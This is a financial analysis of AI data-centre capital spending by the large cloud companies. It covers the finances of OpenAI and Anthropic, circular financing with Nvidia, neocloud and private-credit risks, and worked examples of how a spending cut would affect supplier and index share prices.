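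Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capex in its latest quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. The shortfall of about 10% is at the mild end of Eisman's range, but Microsoft had not decided to spend less. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity by third parties and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year by only 3%.

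### Cash, power and permits

Lack of cash is the most serious reason to expect a slowdown. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. To reach $1 trillion in 2027, the four would have to increase their spending by $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow over those 12 months. The rest must come from growth in their operating cash flow, from lenders or from new shareholders.

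Operating cash flow is growing, but not fast enough to keep up with capital spending. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by about $38 billion over the year, while its purchases of property and equipment rose by $95 billion, mainly because of AI (Amazon, 2026). Meta's shortfall is still small. Its operations brought in $32.8 billion last quarter and its capital spending was $34.9 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion (杨, 2026).

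Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. A European Commission fine and a build-up of inventory lowered its free cash flow further. But Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) in the quarter, more than four times the $9.1 billion shortfall, so it seems to be raising money for future spending.

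Alphabet's roughly $85 billion share issue, which Eisman discussed in June, was its first since 2005, according to Benzinga's *'Big Short' Star Steve Eisman Turns Bearish On Hyperscalers (But Not Nvidia)* (2026). He expected Meta and Microsoft to follow, and compared the hyperscalers to airlines, which must keep buying expensive equipment and have little power to raise prices.

None of these companies is close to running out of money. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive in the financial year to June 2027, and it paid shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and share repurchases last quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. It could spend the repurchase money on data centres instead. A senior credit officer at the rating agency Moody's pointed out that the large cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash.

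Further growth in capex now depends on outside investors, who can change their minds faster than a company can finish a building. This has already affected smaller borrowers. In October the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies fell, and two Australian data centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public, citing market volatility.

Physical limits could also cause spending to fall short. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and many need water for cooling. Eisman said in June that local opposition to this use of energy and water might slow construction. The International Monetary Fund has published a scenario in which AI fulfils its promise but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up. In that scenario, construction runs into bottlenecks, inflation and interest rates rise for a time, and the productivity gains arrive later.

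State moratoriums could also delay construction. Bianchi named Texas, Ohio, Georgia and New Mexico as the states to watch, according to 24/7 Wall St. A ban in one state would stop the projects there, but companies could move some of them elsewhere. Moving them would take time and money, but it wouldn't end the demand for chips.

Capex would still grow strongly in 2027 with the 10% to 20% construction delay she estimates. If a year's planned work takes 10% to 20% longer, companies finish 83% to 91% of it within the year. They would then spend $830–910 billion of the planned $1 trillion, well above this year's $730 billion. Capex would fall below its 2026 level only if the work took more than a third longer, as it would with the 60% to 80% delays she rejected.

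Such delays only postpone spending, but a lack of financing or weak demand can cancel it. A headline about a 30% fall does not show whether spending has been postponed or cancelled.

### Why the companies may keep building

Demand for cloud computing is growing faster than it was a year ago. In the third quarter AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Amazon projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take AWS from an annual pace of $184 billion to about $360 billion. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Google Cloud doubled its revenue and tripled its operating profit to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The cloud divisions of Amazon and Alphabet, at least, are earning more as they expand.

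The companies are short of capacity for now, so they would lose sales by building less. Hood said that demand for Microsoft's services still exceeds supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast.

The cloud companies have also promised to deliver about $1.9 trillion of computing, with a backlog of $578 billion at AWS, $677 billion at Microsoft and $664 billion at Oracle. This backlog is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because much of it depends on a few AI labs that lose money. Microsoft's new commercial bookings also fell 12% from a year earlier, when one very large Azure order had raised the total.

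Rivalry makes a voluntary cut less likely. All four companies might be better off if they all built more slowly, since they would save cash and probably pay less for chips. But a company that cuts alone gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. 鲍 reports that Jassy told investors Amazon has to invest to keep its leading position and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. This pressure could weaken suddenly if investors rewarded one company for cutting its capex, because the other companies' shareholders would then ask for the same.

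### How likely a cut is

The companies have indicated that they will spend more in 2027, but they did so in the second half of October, before the worst of the sell-off in AI shares. They are unlikely to revise their statements formally before they report fourth-quarter results early in 2027. Executives who sounded confident when the index was near its record may be more cautious after a month in which lenders and shareholders became nervous.

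Past forecasts are not much help either. Goldman's November 2025 estimate implied AI capex of about $464 billion in 2026. On the assumptions used above, these four companies alone will spend about $600 billion. That is about 29% more than the estimate, a gap about as large as the fall at the top of Eisman's range.

A shortfall of 10% to 20% against a $1 trillion plan looks quite likely, since construction delays alone could cause it. The $1 trillion is also only Fitzgerald's projection from vague guidance, so part of any shortfall could come from his estimate being too high. A 30% shortfall would leave spending about level with 2026 and probably require tighter financing as well as delays.

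A 30% fall from this year's level is much less likely in 2027. Contracts, unfilled orders and half-built data centres would make such a cut difficult, and the companies would have to reduce their quarterly spending by well over a third within months. It can happen, since telecom capex fell by that much after 2000, but probably only if a large AI lab failed or bond and share investors refused to provide more money.

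### The effect on computing power

Lower capex would slow the growth of AI computing power but would not immediately reduce the amount installed, because capex pays mainly for additions. At one chip every 14 seconds, Amazon installs about 2.25 million a year. If it installed 30% fewer, it would still add about 1.6 million a year, and its total would keep growing as long as it retired fewer than that. Alphabet assumes a useful life of about six years for its servers, so those reaching that age in 2027 date from around 2021, when the companies were buying far less. Newer chips also tend to do more work than the ones they replace, so the computing power added each year could fall by less than the spending. The total would shrink only if companies almost entirely stopped buying for several years or switched off working machines because customers no longer paid enough to cover the electricity.

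## Why the spending depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

A fall in capex of much more than 30% would probably require a large AI lab to fail. Lange quotes Eisman as saying on his 9 November podcast that if OpenAI collapsed, "the hyperscalers I am sure would cut back on their capex". Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle would lose one of their biggest customers, need fewer data centres than they had planned, and order fewer chips. In August Eisman called OpenAI and Anthropic the Achilles heel of the AI boom, according to 金融界's *“大空头”投资者史蒂夫·艾斯曼* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site.

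The severity of this risk depends on how much computing power the two labs buy, how close either is to failing, and who else wants that computing power.

### One dollar, from investor to chipmaker

If Anthropic spends the money it raises from new shares as it spent its money in the third quarter, about 57 cents of each dollar will go to computing. Eisman said in October that Anthropic earned $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, according to 凤凰网's *史诗级IPO前夕，大空头发难* (2026). That implies computing costs of about $10 billion, out of total operating costs of $17.5 billion.

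If Anthropic rents that power from Amazon, the 57 cents become revenue for AWS. Last quarter, Amazon spent about $51 billion on capex for AWS, which had $46 billion of revenue. At that ratio, Amazon spends 63 cents on capex for every 57 cents of revenue. If 65% of the capex pays for servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, the equipment suppliers receive about 41 cents. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so if it supplied all the equipment, it would make about 23 cents of profit. Its actual share is smaller because Amazon also designs its own chips.

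Amazon buys the chips first, with its own or borrowed money, and the lab pays rent on them for years afterwards. It is willing to buy early because the lab has promised to pay. If Amazon began to doubt that promise, it could cut its next chip order long before the lab missed a payment.

### How much the labs buy

Eisman said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic supply about 70% of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, and 25% to 35% of their cloud revenue, according to 金融界's *又一“大空头”质疑AI繁荣* (2026). He qualified the 70% with "as far as I know". Company filings don't show whether these figures are right. Google and Amazon have the largest deals with Anthropic, but both include them in broader totals, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

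The labs' costs set a rough upper limit on their share of cloud revenue. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together had about $110 billion in revenue in the third quarter, so 25% to 35% would be $27 billion to $38 billion. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of probably no more than $12.5 billion, so its total costs were at most about $26 billion. Even if all of OpenAI's costs and Anthropic's computing spending had gone to these three clouds, the labs would have supplied only about 33% of the clouds' revenue.

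A more realistic figure is lower. If computing made up 60% of OpenAI's costs, which is a guess, the two labs spent about $26 billion on it. Some of that went to Oracle, CoreWeave and the rocket company SpaceX, which also rents out data centres. The labs would then have supplied a fifth or less of the cloud revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But those three also sell access to the labs' models to their cloud customers. If Eisman counts those sales too, the lower end of his range is plausible.

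His two estimates imply that AI brings in 36% to 50% of cloud revenue (25 ÷ 70 and 35 ÷ 70). If the labs supply a fifth of cloud revenue, they would account for 40% to 56% of AI revenue. That is well below his 70% estimate, but the cloud companies would still depend heavily on two customers.

Oracle is more dependent on OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. That is half of a $600 billion backlog and 45% of the latest figure, $664 billion. Eisman's "more than half" is therefore correct only if OpenAI has ordered more since. The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annual revenue at its current pace.

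Eisman's figure that five customers owe 70% of Nvidia's receivables comes from the company's quarterly report. The figure covers bills unpaid on a single day, so a customer that received a large delivery just before the quarter ended counts for more than its share of yearly sales. The five are probably hyperscalers and the manufacturers that assemble servers for them. Most of these companies can easily pay, so the risk is that they will order less next time.

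Nvidia's revenue has become less dependent on the hyperscalers. They bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and their share of data centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. But many of these buyers have much less cash than Microsoft or Amazon.

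### The labs' finances

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, when it amended the filing for its initial public offering (IPO). Five days earlier, Eisman had accused the company of leaving them out to hide a slowdown. The results did show a slowdown. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come mostly from leaks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at latest pace | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
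| Recent growth | 47% in a quarter | none in two months |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Available funds | $146.6 billion on 30 September, before its IPO | $130 billion on its balance sheet |
| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion | no published total |
| Shares | public since 19 November | private |

Anthropic's customers paid for 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the loss followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and that the company blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, and also $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges,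 the company made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

Anthropic's net losses were about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with operating losses of $1.3 billion. Nolan attributes most of the third quarter's net loss to Anthropic's convertible notes, which are debts that holders can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The same effect probably explains most of the $42 billion loss for 2025 reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

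OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue covered at most about half of its costs last quarter, and investors paid for the rest. At the end of November its annualised revenue was about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Insiders blamed the poor reception of its newest model and customers who had not increased their spending. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The company replied that it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

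OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. If the $130 billion on its balance sheet is all cash, it could continue at that rate for almost three years without raising money. A sudden failure looks unlikely unless its bills rise much faster than its revenue, as they will if it has to pay Oracle $60 billion a year. It has also had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and the valuation it sought.

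Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It sold the shares at $83 each. They rose above $111 on the first day and closed at just over $97, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December they were at about $120, 45% above the offering price. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 and has no offering price yet, so neither lab's shares have fallen below an offering price.

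### Anthropic's growth and its commitments

Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times as high in the third quarter as a year earlier, which is strong evidence that customers want its models. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the revenue added each quarter fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be a little under five times as high after a year.

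Eisman attributes the slowdown to the end of "tokenmaxxing", when companies encouraged software engineers to use as much AI as they liked with little regard for cost. He also points out that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell by 18%, from $2.08 to $1.70. A less worrying possibility is that customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it may have rented expensive computing power at short notice. The results are consistent with both explanations.

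Most of the growth came from Anthropic's existing customers. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900%. If that measure covers all customers, customers from a year ago account for roughly three quarters of today's revenue. These customers pay largely by usage and can reduce their bills quickly.

Anthropic has much less freedom to reduce its bills. Most of its $895.4 billion of commitments is for computing and infrastructure over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. Spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments come to about $45 billion a year, or about two thirds of annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. Over ten years, they come to about $90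 billion a year, more than all of that revenue. One more quarter of 47% growth would bring revenue to about $100 billion a year, which would cover the $90 billion but leave little for staff and other costs.

Some of the contracts can be ended long before their full value is paid. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029 and could be worth up to $45 billion. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site InterCapital, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

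Growth on this scale shows that customers want the product, but Anthropic must keep growing to pay for what it has ordered. Anthropic's growth also doesn't help Oracle, whose largest customer is OpenAI.

### Circular financing

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI are the best-known example of circular financing. In September 2025 the two companies announced a non-binding plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said OpenAI's existing and planned commitments totaled about 12 gigawatts.

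Under ordinary supplier credit, a long-standing practice, a business pays for goods a month or two after receiving them, usually with money from its own customers. The supplier has a legal claim to a fixed sum and a good idea of when it will arrive. If a supplier buys shares in its customer instead, the customer doesn't have to repay the money. The supplier gets its money back only if the customer succeeds, and its own sales depend on the same success.

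Suppose Nvidia invests $10 in a lab, which spends the $10 on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the chips cost $2.50 to make. Nvidia reports $10 of revenue and $7.50 of gross profit, and owns shares it bought for $10, but its cash has fallen by $2.50. If the lab fails, Nvidia loses a customer and writes off the shares, which turns the $7.50 profit into a $2.50 loss.

A company as profitable as Nvidia can easily afford such losses. The greater danger is that investors and suppliers treat the $10 of revenue as evidence of demand and plan for more.

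Anthropic has similar arrangements. Its backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The two investments could pay for at most half of that contract. Amazon is investing up to $25 billion under an April 2026 agreement, and Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Most of the money for the two contracts combined must come from other sources, mainly customers and other investors.

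Michael Burry, another investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks the problem is much larger. In August he questioned how much of the current and future demand for AI comes from real end customers. He suspected that much of the investment was the same money going round in a circle, and he bet against some leading AI companies. He renewed his criticism around the start of October, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash*.

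Nvidia had already answered Burry in a November 2025 memo to analysts, denying that it relied on financing its customers to increase sales. Kress was less combative in August, when she acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing". Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers have since reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Suppliers account for $390 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers, more than Nvidia's net profit over two quarters. If much of that $150 billion is investment or other financial support, Nvidia's denial is harder to accept now than it was in 2025.

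Anthropic's accounts are evidence against Burry's strongest claim. More than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 over 12 months, and its revenue covers nearly all its costs. Some of those customers may be start-ups spending investors' money, but it is unlikely that most are. OpenAI fits Burry's description better because it needs outside money to cover at least half its costs.

### Neoclouds, private lenders and Oracle

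If a lab stopped paying, Microsoft could cover the gap with profits from software. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius have no such business. They borrow to buy chips, rent them out, and repay their lenders from the rent. They were also among the first buyers of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, so trouble at a neocloud would quickly reduce orders to Nvidia. When the report of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out on 4 December, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%.

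Lenders have already become more cautious. Rijo reports that neoclouds were struggling to borrow in October and that "only 60%" of investors in a Barclays survey saw AI financing as a problem. Altmann, the Barclays strategist, thought many investors were in a "denial phase", the stage of a bubble when they dismiss the first decline. The survey is weak evidence of denial, because 60% is a majority. Altmann also said an overwhelming share of investors were still optimistic about AI, which means many of them must see the problem and own the shares anyway.

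Private credit, which is lending by investment firms instead of by banks or through publicly traded bonds, is another weak point. In June, two such firms, Apollo and Blackstone, were arranging about $36 billion in debt for a new company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. No one had publicly confirmed at the time that the deal had closed.

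The chip designer Broadcom was to cover part of the loss on the safer portions of the debt if the chips were worth less than expected. Lenders wanted that protection because AI chips lose value quickly. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would own used chips at a time when other owners might be selling theirs too.

Slok, Apollo's chief economist, told the Washington Post in July that "this AI thing better work out". Zitron (2026) goes further in *AI Had Better Work Out*, arguing that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to someday earn single-digit billions, and only if OpenAI and Anthropic can afford their computing power. He is right that the boom depends on the labs' ability to pay. But his estimate of the returns is too low, since Google Cloud alone made an operating profit of $11.1 billion last quarter, although not all of it came from AI.

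Oracle is much larger than the neoclouds and has an established software business, but it shares some of their problems. It is building data centres for customers that will pay later, and one of them accounts for about half of its backlog. Its credit rating is already the lowest investment grade. Another cut would force some bond funds to sell its debt and would raise its borrowing costs when it needs to borrow more.

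### A price war with Chinese models

Eisman thinks a price war is the most likely cause of trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued in August that if cheaper Chinese models took enough customers, the two companies would have to cut prices, and "then we have trouble". Chip shares had fallen sharply in July after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but had recovered most of the loss by mid-August. Eisman declined then to predict a price war until Anthropic published its accounts. By late October he thought that Chinese models were taking market share. He doubted that a company competing mainly on price could meet commitments as large as Anthropic's.

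Lower prices can increase the demand for chips even while they hurt the labs. If a lab halves its prices and customers use its models twice as much, its revenue stays the same. But if each use needs as much computing as before, its computing costs double. The hyperscalers and Nvidia then sell more, as long as the lab can pay them.

A customer who switches to a Chinese model still needs computing power and may rent it from the same American cloud companies. But many cheap models cost less because they need less computing for each answer, so total demand for chips rises only if use grows faster than efficiency.

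Anthropic's results suggest that use was still growing much faster than prices were falling. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher use added about $6 billion, ten times the amount lost to price cuts. This was a mild test, because $600 million is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue and a price war would involve much deeper cuts.

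OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn while Google's latest model gained market share. In early December, Amazon released Ergo, an American model that customers can also run themselves, so cheap competition now comes from the United States as well as China.

A price war would be most dangerous for a lab that has signed contracts for fixed amounts of computing power. Having promised to pay for the data centres, the lab could go bankrupt even while the use of AI grew rapidly.

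### If one lab failed

If a lab failed, other customers would probably take over much of the computing power it was using. The lab's customers would still want AI, and most would move to a rival, which would then need more chips. Microsoft and Amazon report that they are short of capacity, and Anthropic has been paying extra for computing power at short notice.

The transfer would take time. Anthropic's computing costs rose by about $4.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If OpenAI spends about $15 billion a quarter on computing, Anthropic would need three or four quarters of similar growth to take over all of that spending. Google and others could shorten that time, but rents would probably fall in the meantime. Some equipment would also be hard to transfer, because software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Google's or Amazon's without changes.

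A hyperscaler that suddenly had OpenAI's capacity to rent out could use it to supply other customers and postpone building new data centres. Capex could therefore fall sharply even if every existing chip found a new user. This is the best argument for Eisman's claim that the hyperscalers would cut back, and it doesn't depend on his 70% figure.

The length of the cut would depend on why the lab failed. If OpenAI failed because Anthropic and Google had taken its customers, total demand would still be growing, and construction could resume once the spare capacity was in use. Oracle and the neoclouds would suffer most, since they might have to accept lower rents on chips they had bought with borrowed money. If OpenAI failed because customers would not pay enough to cover the cost of computing, Anthropic would face the same problem. No buyer would be ready to replace OpenAI, and the hyperscalers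 would have little reason to resume building.

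## How a spending cut would reach share prices

When hyperscalers cut capex, they keep more cash, but the companies that make chips and equip data centres lose sales. The index includes both groups, so the effect on it depends on how much value the suppliers lose and how investors judge the hyperscalers' savings.

### What happens to a supplier

Orders fall first, and they can fall more sharply than the customer's needs do. Suppose a cloud company installs 100 chips a quarter and keeps another 50 in stock. If its needs drop to 70 a quarter, a stock of 35 is enough, so it can use 15 of the spare chips and order 55. It uses 30% fewer chips but orders 45% fewer, at least for that quarter. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, warned in October that it could quickly turn the shortage of AI hardware into a glut, 华尔街见闻 reports.

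The supplier's profit then falls by a larger percentage than its revenue, because some of its costs stay the same. The example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out tax, though its 50% profit margin is close to Nvidia's 56% in its latest quarter.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 |
| Variable costs (30% of revenue) | 30 | 21 |
| Fixed costs | 20 | 20 |
| Profit | 50 | 29 |
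| Earnings multiple | 25 | 20 |
| Value of the company | 1,250 | 580 |

The supplier's revenue falls by 30%, but its profit falls by 42% because it still has to pay its engineers and rent. The company's value falls by about 54% because investors also pay less for each dollar of profit.

Investors pay less for each dollar of a company's profit because they expect slower growth. In a simple textbook model, a company pays out all its profit and grows at the same rate forever. Its earnings multiple is 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return investors demand and *g* is the growth rate. If investors demand 10% and expect growth of 6%, they pay 25 times next year's profit. If expected growth falls to 5%, they pay 20 times.

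The multiple could also rise if investors expected orders to recover within a year, because they would then value the supplier on its later profits. A value of 1,000 would be only 20% lower than before, but 34 times the reduced profit of 29. The value would fall by 54% only if investors believed that some of the growth was permanently lost.

Suppliers with lower margins are more vulnerable if they depend entirely on AI. Take a maker of electrical equipment with revenue of 100, variable costs of 70 and fixed costs of 20. If all its customers were building AI data centres, a 30% fall in their orders would reduce its profit from 10 to 1. If those customers accounted for only a third of its sales, the same fall would reduce its revenue by 10% and its profit from 10 to 7.

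Lower prices hurt a supplier more than lower volumes do. If the chip company in the table sold as many chips as before at a 30% lower price, its variable costs would stay at 30 and its profit would fall by 60%, to 20. 金融界 reports that the bank UBS expects worldwide AI investment to rise from almost $1 trillion this year to about $1.4 trillion in 2027, mainly because memory chips are becoming more expensive. If memory prices fell, the hyperscalers could spend less and still install as many machines, and the memory makers would bear the loss. Some of that loss would not affect the index, because Samsung and SK Hynix are Korean companies.

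Ben Snider, Goldman Sachs' chief US equity strategist, estimates that in Goldman's adverse case, lower chip prices would reduce the whole index's earnings by about 10%, because chipmakers' margins have risen so much. If the index's price-to-earnings ratio stayed the same, the index would also fall by about 10%, which is enough for a correction.

### What happens to a hyperscaler

In another illustrative example, a hyperscaler has operating cash flow of 150 and capex of 160. Its free cash flow is minus 10, so it has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. A 30% cut lowers its capex to 112 and raises its free cash flow to plus 38.

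Shareholders gain from the cut if the cancelled projects would have earned less than the return shareholders demand. Suppose shareholders demand 10% a year, and the projects would have cost 48 and earned 5% a year after the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Those earnings of 2.4 a year would be worth 24 to shareholders, so cancelling the projects leaves them 24 better off. If the projects would have earned 15% a year, they would be worth 72, and cancelling them would leave shareholders 24 worse off.

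Investors also have to work out why the company is spending less. If chips have become cheaper or a building is late, the company may still have more customers than it can serve. If new bookings have nearly stopped or machines stand idle, the data centres it already owns are probably worth less too. Free cash flow is a poor guide to the reason because it improves in both cases. If weak demand reduced the operating cash flow in the example by a tenth, to 135, free cash flow after the cut would still be positive, at 23.

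The fall in Alphabet's share price after its October results is some evidence that investors would welcome spending restraint. Ma writes that the shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after the company reported a larger cash shortfall and kept to its heavy spending plans. Google Cloud's revenue had just doubled, so weak demand is unlikely to have caused the fall. However, Alphabet's net income had also fallen, so the spending plans may not explain the whole drop.

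### Why depreciation stays high

A spending cut improves a hyperscaler's cash flow immediately, but its reported profit can keep falling for years because depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment, depends on earlier purchases.

Suppose all the hyperscaler's equipment lasts six years and depreciation starts the year after purchase. The company spent 30 a year for three years, then 40, 60, 100 and 160. It then cuts spending to 112 a year and keeps it there, while its operating cash flow stays at 150. Leaving out tax and interest, its profit is operating cash flow minus depreciation.

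| | Capex | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the cut | 160 | −10 | 48 | 102 |
| Year of the cut | 112 | 38 | 70 | 80 |
| One year later | 112 | 38 | 84 | 66 |
| Two years later | 112 | 38 | 97 | 53 |
| Five years later | 112 | 38 | 120 | 30 |

Depreciation keeps rising for five years after the cut, because cheap old equipment becomes fully depreciated while the company is still depreciating its expensive purchases from the boom. A real hyperscaler's operating cash flow should grow as it gains customers for its new data centres. In this example, operating cash flow would have to grow by 22 in the year of the cut just to keep profit level.

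Unfinished data centres add to the delay, because depreciation starts only when they open. Perkins compares this to the teaser rates on subprime mortgages. AI labs likewise do not record the rent on a data centre as a cost until it is in use. Perkins thinks AI companies' finances could look fundamentally different within 12 months as more sites open. Snider also expects depreciation to hold down the index's profits from 2027.

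### From AI shares to the index

The return on the index is a weighted average. If *w* is the weight of AI shares, then:

index return = *w* × return on AI shares + (1 − *w*) × return on all other shares

How far AI shares would have to fall to bring the index down by 10% or 20% depends a good deal on whether other shares move as well.

| AI weight | Fall in the index | Fall in AI shares if others are flat | If others fall 5% | If others rise 5% |
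|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 17% | 13% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 18% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 43% | 58% |

A spending cut would affect three groups of AI shares differently: chipmakers and their equipment suppliers (about 16% of the index), hyperscalers (17%) and the other companies in the wide definition (26%). If the first group lost 54%, as in the supplier example, that would lower the index by 8.6%. If investors also valued the hyperscalers 10% higher because of their savings, the index's total loss would be 6.9%. If they instead valued the hyperscalers 10% lower and the other AI companies 15% lower, the total loss would be 14.2%.

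A 30% fall in capex could therefore cause a correction, as the headline on Puri's article warned, but whether it would depends on how the hyperscalers' share prices move. The 54% figure is also on the high side for the whole group, because many chipmakers also sell to phone, computer and car makers. None of these combinations comes close to a bear market, which would require the rest of the market to fall too.

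### What prices already include

Share prices depend on what investors expected before a cut, which these examples leave out. On the most likely reading of Eisman's 30%, capex in 2027 would be $700 billion instead of the planned $1 trillion, which is 4% less than this year. If the supplier's revenue followed the same path, it would fall from 100 to 96, and its profit from 50 to 47. Investors who had counted on the full $1 trillion would have expected revenue of 137 and a profit of 76, so profit would be 6% lower than this year's and 38% lower than they had forecast.

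Suppliers' share prices could fall even without a spending cut. If capex rises from $730 billion to $1 trillion and then stays there, suppliers' sales grow by 37% in the first year and not at all in the second. Sales would be at a record high, but shares priced for rapid growth would probably fall.

Perkins makes a stronger claim, that slower growth in capex could by itself cause financial stress. He compares it to the subprime crisis, which he says began when growth in house prices slowed, before prices fell. AI labs promise to pay data centre operators, the operators borrow against those promises, and the labs need new money from investors to keep their promises. This arrangement describes OpenAI better than Anthropic.

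Goldman's forecasts show how profits could disappoint during a spending boom. The bank expects worldwide AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, while growth in US corporate earnings slows from 36% to 11%, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). A later forecast, which excludes the accounting effects of big technology companies' stakes in other businesses, shows a milder slowdown, from about 30% to 18%, according to 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026).

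Goldman expects the index's companies to earn $460 per share in 2028, 11% more than in 2027. It bases this on AI investment adding less to growth and chipmakers' margins narrowing. Other analysts expect $499 on average. At 15 times that $499, the index would stand at 7,485, close to its level of about 7,400 in early December, by 24/7 Wall St.'s figures. If investors adopted Goldman's forecast and paid the same multiple, the index would fall by 8%, to 6,900. If they also lowered the multiple to 14, it would fall by 14% in total, to 6,440, a correction even though profits would still be growing by 11%.

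Part of this adjustment may already have happened. Goldman attributes the recent fall in share prices and multiples to doubts about profits in 2028 and beyond, according to 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026). Investors remain fairly confident about 2027, but the range of forecasts for 2028 is now much wider. Yardeni (2026) writes in *Tug-of-War* that markets increasingly priced in an AI investment bust during November, and considers the sell-off larger than the facts justified. Goldman's chip analysts also suspect that investors expect data centre construction to peak sooner than it will, according to 财联社's *高盛2027年半导体展望* (2026). They expect the chip industry to keep growing into 2028.

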